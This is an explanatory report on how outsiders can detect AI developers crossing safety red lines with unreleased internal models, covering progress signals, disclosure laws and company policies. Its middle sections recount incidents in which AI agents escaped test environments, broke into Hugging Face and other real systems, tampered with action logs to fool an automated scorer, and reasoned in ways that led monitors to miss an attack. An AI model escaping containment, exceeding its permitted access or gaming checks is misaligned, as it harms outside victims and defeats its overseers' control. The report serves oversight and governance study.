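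Google DeepMind's public statements are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and although AI wrote most of its production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

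The company's research may have changed quickly in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely for the kind of assistance Google DeepMind had already described in October. He also had a commercial reason to make the gains sound impressive. Tests of the released Gemini models can't settle the question, because outsiders would expect an above-trend score from either more computing power or self-improvement.

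### How long a change of pace stays hidden

Launches should eventually reveal a large change of pace, whatever its cause. To see how long that could take, suppose the time horizons of a company's internal models have been doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate for public models. At month 0, AI systems take over much more of the research, and horizons start doubling every 1.8 months. Suppose also that the company always releases a model four months after its staff start using it.

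If the internal horizon is 1 at month 0, it is 2^(t/1.8) after t months. Under the old trend it would have been 2^(t/3.6). The best public model is always as good as the best internal model was four months earlier.

| Month | Best internal model | Internal model under the old trend | Best public model | Public model under the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
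| 6 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 47.0 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 3.2 |

Until month 4, every launch fits the old trend, because staff were already using those models before the change. By then the internal horizon is 4.7 times its starting level, compared with 2.2 times under the old trend. Release lags don't reveal the change either, since they are still exactly four months.

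Strong results from the first few launches after that could easily be luck. Suppose the company releases a model every two months, and a typical model lands above or below the trend by a factor of 1.5 because models vary in quality and the tests are imprecise. The model released in month 6 is about 1.5 times better than the old trend predicts, which is unremarkable. The one in month 8 is 2.2 times better, but a single breakthrough could explain that. By month 10 the difference is a factor of 3.2, nearly three times the typical deviation on a logarithmic scale, and the models have moved further from the old trend with each release. A careful observer could now be fairly confident that the pace had changed, but the internal horizon would already be 47 times its starting level.

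A shorter lag would help a great deal. If the company released its models after one month instead of four, the same observer would reach the same confidence in month 7, when the internal horizon was about 15 times its starting level. But a real change would probably be more gradual than this one, and so harder to spot. A time horizon is also only a rough guide to how well a model does research.

Actual changes in the pace of AI progress have taken a long time to establish. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, but its analysis includes a model released 19 months later, in November 2025. Observers may well have suspected the change sooner. Even with that much data, METR's time horizons indicate a 40% acceleration in October 2024 instead.

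Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos in 2026, which may have been luck. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and concluded that the internal models ruled out a jump alone but fit a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This matters for the red line on self-improvement because one jump could come from a single larger training run, while a lasting increase in speed is better evidence that the research process has changed.

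### Is computing power a better signal?

Training a strong model takes a lot of computing power, and data centres are much harder to hide than software. Proposals to police AI by monitoring chips therefore assume that developers can't build dangerous models without very large training runs.

That assumption now looks weaker. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier training. backslashN fears that developers with unmonitored computing power may already be close to building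 dangerous models. A reply in the same thread points out that Kaplan said only "most", so the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Kaplan's statement covers only released models, so it gives no figure for Model 2 or anything else Anthropic has kept internal.

If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 29,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. A developer with 500,000 such chips would need only about 6% of them for the run, and outsiders would struggle to tell these from the chips serving customers. The computation needed also falls as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

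The amount of computing power a company uses would be an especially poor indicator of automated research. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so someone with perfect figures for the size of every training run could have missed it. How a company divides its computing power might be more informative. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how much computing power they use for improving capabilities, serving customers and other work, and that independent auditors check the figures. Such figures would clearly show if a company moved most of its chips from customers to research.

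Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki wants to use it to set common limits on development. It describes what a model has learned rather than the resources used to train it. In November OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

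Outsiders could not see this break for about nine months, although customers had been using some of the models. Broad capability indexes didn't show a matching break. METR has suggested that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a large change in the underlying model can have little effect on the scores outsiders watch.

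But the break isn't necessarily a sign of automated research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary causes explain most of it. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted its test data was limited.

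Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company that had to keep its loss above a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan acknowledges that developers rarely publish their loss figures, and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated to do so because the figures show competitors where it stands. Outsiders therefore depend on developers to volunteer the most informative measure of the underlying model.

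### What launches reveal afterwards

Public evidence is still useful. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, even without internal models. Outsiders can also infer from a model's release date when its developer must have had its abilities at the latest. If a model released in August can carry out a serious cyberattack alone, its developer had that ability by August, and probably had it in the spring. A regulator that suspects a breach for this reason can ask for the company's records.

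Launches and benchmark scores can be enough to reveal a breach when a company crosses the red line by releasing a system. The Global Call's example red line on cyberattacks prohibits the uncontrolled release of dangerous agents, so the launch itself is the breach, and outsiders can start testing the same day. Product tests and user complaints can also reveal many breaches of the red lines on mass persuasion, posing as a human and harm to children. Some people would be harmed before anyone intervened, but a regulator could still order the company to change or withdraw the product.

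Launches are less useful for showing whether a developer has broken the ban on deploying models that help people build weapons of mass destruction. Experts can test a model on sale, but if it gives them no dangerous help, that may only mean that its safeguards held. If the developer has released the model's files for anyone to download, testers can remove the safeguards and measure directly how much the model can help, but by then the developer can't recall the copies.

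For the Beijing lines on weapons and cyberattack, a launch can only prove that a breach has already happened. That proof would be enough to punish a company, and the prospect of punishment might deter others if they expected to release their models eventually. But the proof would come too late to prevent a theft or an accident in the months before release, and there would be no launch to provide it if a company kept the model for itself.

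For automated research, launches can at best justify an investigation. In the worked example, outsiders become confident in month 10 that the pace has changed, but they still don't know why. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly notes that it could take longer to judge a forecast from public evidence if companies don't quickly release their most powerful systems. To find out whether AI systems did the work without human help, investigators would need internal records or information from people inside the company.

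## How have unreleased models come to light without an announcement?

In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke into another company's computers, and the public learned of the model because investigators were looking for the attacker. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into real systems too. Reporters and employees have revealed other unreleased models. But a developer can't reveal a breach it hasn't noticed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic missed serious incidents that year, one for days and the other for months.

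### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into several of its internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's notice, which considered whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model that had none. The attacker was in fact using a model that no outsider had access to.

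Hugging Face first tried to analyse its records of the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. This slowed the investigation, and the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves.

OpenAI published its account in a technical report in August. It had been testing an internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had removed its product safeguards to find the limits of the model's skill. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.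 GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the research model was responsible for most of the activity.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert shows agents scanning the internal network | Staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert follows the crash of an internal service | Staff find that agents had taken control of the service, block the flaws and resume testing on 7 July |
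| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigate and start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare what they have found | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
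| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

OpenAI's alarms worked on 27 June and 5 July, but its staff misjudged the problem. On 27 June, staff discovered that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. In July, they treated the problem mainly as a software flaw and reported it to the service's developer. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. If OpenAI had ended the test on 27 June and not restarted it, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

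OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned separate attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. While investigating those attacks, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

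An attacker trying to hide from both companies might not have left these clues. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents did tamper with records of their own actions. But METR and Redwood Research, which studied the week of the attack at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents were trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack, and OpenAI didn't know about it for a week.

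The public learned of the attack five days after it began and of its cause after ten. By then, eight weeks had passed since agents first reached the internet through the same internal service. OpenAI's first account of the model was misleading. On 21 July it called the model "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that it planned to release it. In August it described the model as a prototype that it had never intended to release and that only a few staff had used. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's August report also disclosed a second internal-only model, from the same family as Astra, which had attacked the company's own systems on 19 July. Without the attack, outsiders might never have heard of either model.

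The attack is better evidence about red lines than most voluntary announcements, because it shows what the agents did when nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The agents clearly acted on their own, so any dispute over whether they crossed the Beijing line on cyberattack would be about how much damage they did or could have done. They also gained administrator rights inside two companies, which fits a literal reading of the Beijing line on seeking power. OpenAI regards their behaviour as a by-product of trying to solve the test, but that line has no exception for systems that seek power as a means to another goal.

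### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing records of hacking tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

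In each test, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned what had happened only through its own review, weeks or months later. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

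Anthropic did not review most of its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, and the three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in every 23,500. A company that reviews a random 5% of its runs and recognises every incident it sees has a 5% chance of catching an incident confined to one run, and about a 19% chance of catching one spread over four.

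The July search missed a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for METR. The model was released in February, but the public did not learn of the break-in until 9 September. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access and found nothing else of similar severity.

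When Anthropic tested its new AI monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A developer may therefore overlook a breach because the model's reasoning made it look harmless, even if the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

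Anthropic also corrected its first account. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, and found some reassurance in the internal model's decision to stop. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers re-ran the internal model from various points in the incident, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis. Both companies' experience suggests that a regulator should treat a prompt disclosure as a reason to investigate, and be slow to judge the model's safety from it.

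An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found another case. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of its tests in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In October Anthropic reported less serious behaviour as part of an effort to publish more often about what its models do. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic notified the US government agencies involved, briefed the White House and judged the impact minimal.

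In one of these cases, an outsider held the evidence without knowing it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, but an unreleased model could have sent the same tip, and the police would have been no more likely to notice.

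### A pause that customers couldn't see

OpenAI noticed the next escape by one of its models much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run, meant to have access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further, as Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The pause ended on 1 October.

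The public learned of the escape and the pause on 25 September, when OpenAI published a document about them. Customers could not have noticed the pause, because ChatGPT and the company's other public services had kept running normally. The operators of the chatbot service might have found some trace of the visit, but they had little reason to look. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the news would probably have had to come from an employee.

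OpenAI disclosed a failure that had apparently harmed nobody, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that developers will report on themselves. But it did so only two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when people were already watching the company closely. It also lost only one training run, which it said it would not restart, and less than two weeks of work on its best models.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites, and noted that it was the second in three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. Such a failure would matter for the Global Call's example red line on shutdown, which covers systems that people cannot stop immediately. OpenAI did stop the run, so someone applying that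 red line would need to know how long that took and whether the same method would work on a model that resisted.

### Leaks and employees

Reporters can reveal a model before its developer is ready to announce it. The public learned from Fortune's March story about Mythos Preview that a stronger model was coming, but the full test results and the account of the model's misbehaviour came out only in Anthropic's own documents later.

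A model becomes harder to keep secret once other organisations have access. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) says that within days of Mythos Preview's limited release in April, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access through a supplier. Anthropic had already announced that model, but a similar lapse could expose an unannounced one, as might have happened when a government employee leaked access to xAI's models in 2025. Relying on such lapses would be a bad way to police red lines, because the people who gain access may want to use a dangerous model themselves.

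Employees are a more promising source, since they may know about a breach that leaves no trace outside the company. The chance that at least one speaks out depends partly on how many know. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of telling the public, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 20 people and 92% with 500. Real decisions aren't independent, because one colleague's example can encourage or frighten others. Still, few staff had used the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so few could have warned the public about it beforehand.

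Employees accused of leaking can lose their jobs. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers around the start of October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and that the company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust".

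There is no evidence that any of the five revealed an unreleased model. Companies also have good reasons to protect some information, such as details of a working cyberattack. But outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has punished a careless leak or an inconvenient warning. Colleagues deciding whether to speak may find it hard too, and their safest choice is to say nothing.

Anonymity is probably the main protection for staff who talk to reporters. Mills' sources relied on it in November. But readers can't judge what an anonymous source could have known, and a source who hands over documents or test scores risks being identified. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to the authorities but may not cover someone who tells a newspaper about a secret model.

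A company can also give its staff permission to speak. For METR's investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic agreed that employees could share confidential information with the investigators. This lets staff provide evidence without risking their jobs, and METR can check what they say against the transcripts. But the permission covers an investigation Anthropic had already agreed to, so it does little to help an employee who knows about a breach the company wants to hide.

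### Comparing the routes

| Route | Example | Time until the public knew | What came out | Could it work if no outsider was harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A victim notices and the developer makes the link | Hugging Face | 10 days from the start of the break-in | An internal model, its hacking ability and failures of control | No |
| The developer searches old records | Anthropic's four break-ins | At least three months for the earliest disclosed in July; seven to eight for the one from January | An internal model, what four models did and why nobody noticed | Yes, if it looks for the right thing and publishes |
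| The developer's monitoring catches it | OpenAI's September escape | 5 days | The escape, the gap behind it and the pause | Yes, if it publishes |
| Reporters find out | Mythos Preview | Unknown; 12 days before the announcement | That a stronger model existed | Yes, if they find a source |
| Employees speak anonymously | Mills' report | Unknown | Claims about strong models that were hard to contain, without measurements | Yes, if enough people know |

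The table includes only incidents that became public. Incidents that stay hidden for a long time are less likely to have become public yet, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table shows. The table also overrepresents hacking, because a break-in leaves records on somebody else's computers. A model that could help design a biological weapon might answer a tester's questions and leave no evidence outside the developer's own files.

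A developer might cross the red line on self-improvement by letting AI agents design, train and test its next model with no human help, inside a properly sealed data centre. There would be no victim to start an investigation. Monitors that look for escapes would have nothing to report, because the agents would be doing what managers had asked. Old transcripts could show how little people had contributed, but a company would have to decide to look for that. Anthropic's large search looked for signs of internet access instead.

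In that case the managers would know what they had approved but might not disclose it, and the public would then depend on employees to reveal it. At first many employees would notice agents taking over their work, which makes a leak more likely than it would be for a small secret project. But as a company automates more of its research, it needs fewer researchers, so fewer people will know enough to expose it.

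## What must developers report about models they never release?

As of December 2026, a developer that keeps a strong model for its own staff has to tell the public very little about it. California requires large developers to send officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules probably also cover some internal models. But none of these laws requires a developer to publish which models its staff use or what those models can do. Most detailed public accounts of unreleased models come from documents that companies publish voluntarily, such as Anthropic's risk reports, and the companies decide which models to cover.

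### The laws

| Rules | Status | Does internal use alone trigger a duty? | What the developer must report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Probably, if the use is in the EU | A general safety framework and serious incidents; detailed model reports once a model is on the market | The European Commission's AI Office | Possibly the model's name, on an official list |
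| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | The safety framework; anonymised incident data each year from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | The same summary, normally every three months; critical incidents within 72 hours; a statement of who the developer is every two years | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The safety framework; anonymised incident data each year from 2028 |
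| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | Yes, but with little to enforce it | Code, training data and the model itself, on request | Department of Energy | Little; Congress gets annual updates |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They report what they find only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in a summary due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they set by notifying the office in writing.

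A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. Restricted release counts, so a company that gives a covered model to 40 chosen customers must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Sharing the model with an outside evaluator or with thousands of employees doesn't count.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Public.Law's copy of the state code, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date when checked on 10 November.

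The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's in several places. A developer that wants a different reporting schedule needs the state's agreement. Officials may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's list of shareable documents includes reports from employees and reports of incidents but not these summaries. New York also bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but doesn't have to name any models.

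The EU's AI Act mainly regulates products, so its treatment of internal models depends on several linked definitions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, January 2026) traces them. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Most models that staff use for substantial work need tools and connections that would make them part of an AI system.

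The same recital exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but it adds that the obligations for models with systemic risk should always apply. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of such models while protecting trade secrets. If these duties apply to internal models, the EU's rules come closest of the four sets to creating a public register. But the Act's definition refers to own use "in the Union", so a company that limited a model to its American offices could argue that it had no duties under the Act for that model.

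The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, asks for a detailed report on each model's abilities and risks once the model is on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for internal models, officials would mostly see the company's general framework and would learn more only after a serious incident. This is hard to reconcile with the recital, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should also be due. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

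Officials would get the most information under the proposed federal law, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers that use a model only internally would arguably have to comply too. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as letting a model out of the developer's custody. The ban would not affect a company that never meant to release its model.

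### What counts as reportable

The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which according to Kaplan excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026. A developer covered because of one large model doesn't have to report incidents involving a smaller one, even if the smaller one is more capable. California only encourages such reports. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to act on that advice.

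Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This covers much of what the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks are meant to prevent.

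Self-improvement is not one of the dangers the laws list. A developer whose AI agents designed and trained its next model with no human help would have to discuss this in its summary only if its own assessment connected it to a listed danger. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they reveal little about breaches of the red lines on military use and surveillance.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still, and on a plain reading the attack on Hugging Face may not have met it. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. It is debatable whether that covers agents that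 tampered with records to fool a test's automated scorer, as OpenAI's apparently did. If OpenAI filed a report with California, the public has no right to see it, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests.

The deadlines wouldn't have sped up the main disclosures of 2026 by much. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face incident a day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible, well within both states' limits. Anthropic identified three break-ins by 24 July and announced them on 30 July. If they had qualified, New York's 72-hour rule would have required a confidential report by 27 July. The longest delays came before the companies noticed anything. The laws do little about those delays because the deadlines run only from when the developer learns of the incident, so Anthropic could miss a break-in for seven months and still report it on time.

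### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules: their scope is unclear, assessments don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators can't know which systems exist.

The main example of unclear scope is the word "extensively", which neither state law defines. Both laws require a developer's framework to explain how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". But a model could go from occasional experiments to running much of the company's research without anyone making an identifiable decision to use it extensively. The problem is less serious for the summaries due every three months, because the duty to send them refers to internal use of any extent.

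Kwon and Casper suggest basing reporting duties on what a system does, such as performing work the company relies on, or on whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure. Another option is to require a report once the total computing power used to run a model passes a set limit. Officials could verify that more easily, but the rule might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

The amendment New York adopted in March leaves "extensively" undefined, though the state can write regulations. Another bill in the New York State Senate would require rules setting minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028.

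Internal systems also change too quickly for periodic assessments to keep up. Because no customers depend on a stable version, staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then makes many small changes, none of which it considers material. By March the system may be far more capable, although nothing has triggered a new disclosure. The EU's Code ties reassessment to events such as access to new tools, but the developer decides whether these materially undermine its earlier conclusions.

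The third gap is the hardest to close. Officials can often demand more information, but only if they know whom to ask and what to ask for, and a company could run a powerful internal model for years without giving them a reason to ask. Officials will be able to use New York's register to identify which companies to question, but not which models to ask about. The EU's notification rule could reveal more, if it applies. Without it, a regulator learns about an internal model mostly from its developer, which has the most to lose if the regulator objects.

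### What companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further than the state laws by requiring public reports. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. Anthropic must include an internal model if it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of any internal model it judges significantly riskier in these ways.

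Under Anthropic's policy, only risks from misalignment or automated research require the company to include an internal model in a report. If a model became much better at helping to design biological weapons but no more dangerous in those two ways, Anthropic could leave it out for as long as only staff used it. The policy's table of dangerous capabilities also has no separate entry for cyberattacks. The reporting commitment is therefore strongest on self-improvement, where the state laws are weakest, and weaker on biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are two of the clearest red lines. In its February report, Anthropic went beyond this minimum and said it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally.

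A report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier, as the August one did. Mowshowitz thought a month's delay would have been fine a year before but now seemed long. The gap between reports matters more. If Anthropic takes the full six months, its next report will appear in mid-February 2027, and a model that staff started using on 16 July 2026, the day after the last report's cut-off, could stay undisclosed for seven months. At the current pace, time horizons would nearly quadruple over those seven months. A model that staff adopted after one cut-off and retired before the next might never have to be reported. The 30-day deadline should get the most dangerous models disclosed sooner, once Anthropic has recognised the danger.

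Anthropic may redact a report for legal reasons, to protect its intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, or for other reasons it doesn't list. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July, all staff with regular clearance saw it too, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

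Anthropic can also revise its own definitions, and it changed the policy four times between February and July 2026. The July revision clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold for automated research, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress would be a reason not to expect that. This is a reasonable argument, but AI could then be doing most of a company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as other things were slowing the company down.

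The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted in 2025 promised less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, covered important agents used only by staff if those agents substantially advanced the frontier, but it tied publishing results to major deployments. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research. Neither framework promised regular public reports on unreleased models. OpenAI did more for Astra, which it planned to sell, but it published nothing about the research model that attacked Hugging Face until after the attack.

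Anthropic has had another reason to disclose since it began selling shares to the public. In its prospectus, the company warned that it might soon meet its own threshold for automated research. US securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, and a lawsuit could cost a company of Anthropic's size far more than a state fine. But the law doesn't require companies to list their internal models. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't breach the main rule against misleading statements, unless it makes something else the company said misleading. A company therefore takes less legal risk by saying little about its internal models than by describing them misleadingly.

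### What a fuller report would contain

Charnock and colleagues examined what developers should disclose about internal models in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They found little earlier guidance on specifics. They sort the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind. Companies could use their framework for public documents and for private reports under new rules such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice.

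The table shows that all four categories matter for red lines. Its last two columns compare them with what SB 53 and Anthropic's policy require for a model that only staff use.

| Category | A question it helps to answer | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Can the model carry out a serious cyberattack alone? | Only if the confidential summary mentions it | Test results and other evidence, for models the policy covers |
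| Usage | How much research do AI systems do without human help? | Only if the confidential summary mentions it | No separate requirement |
| Safety mitigations | Can staff stop the model, and would they notice if it deceived them? | A general public description | The measures in place and how well they work |
| Governance | Who approved the model's use, and on what evidence? | A general public description | How the company decided to start using it |

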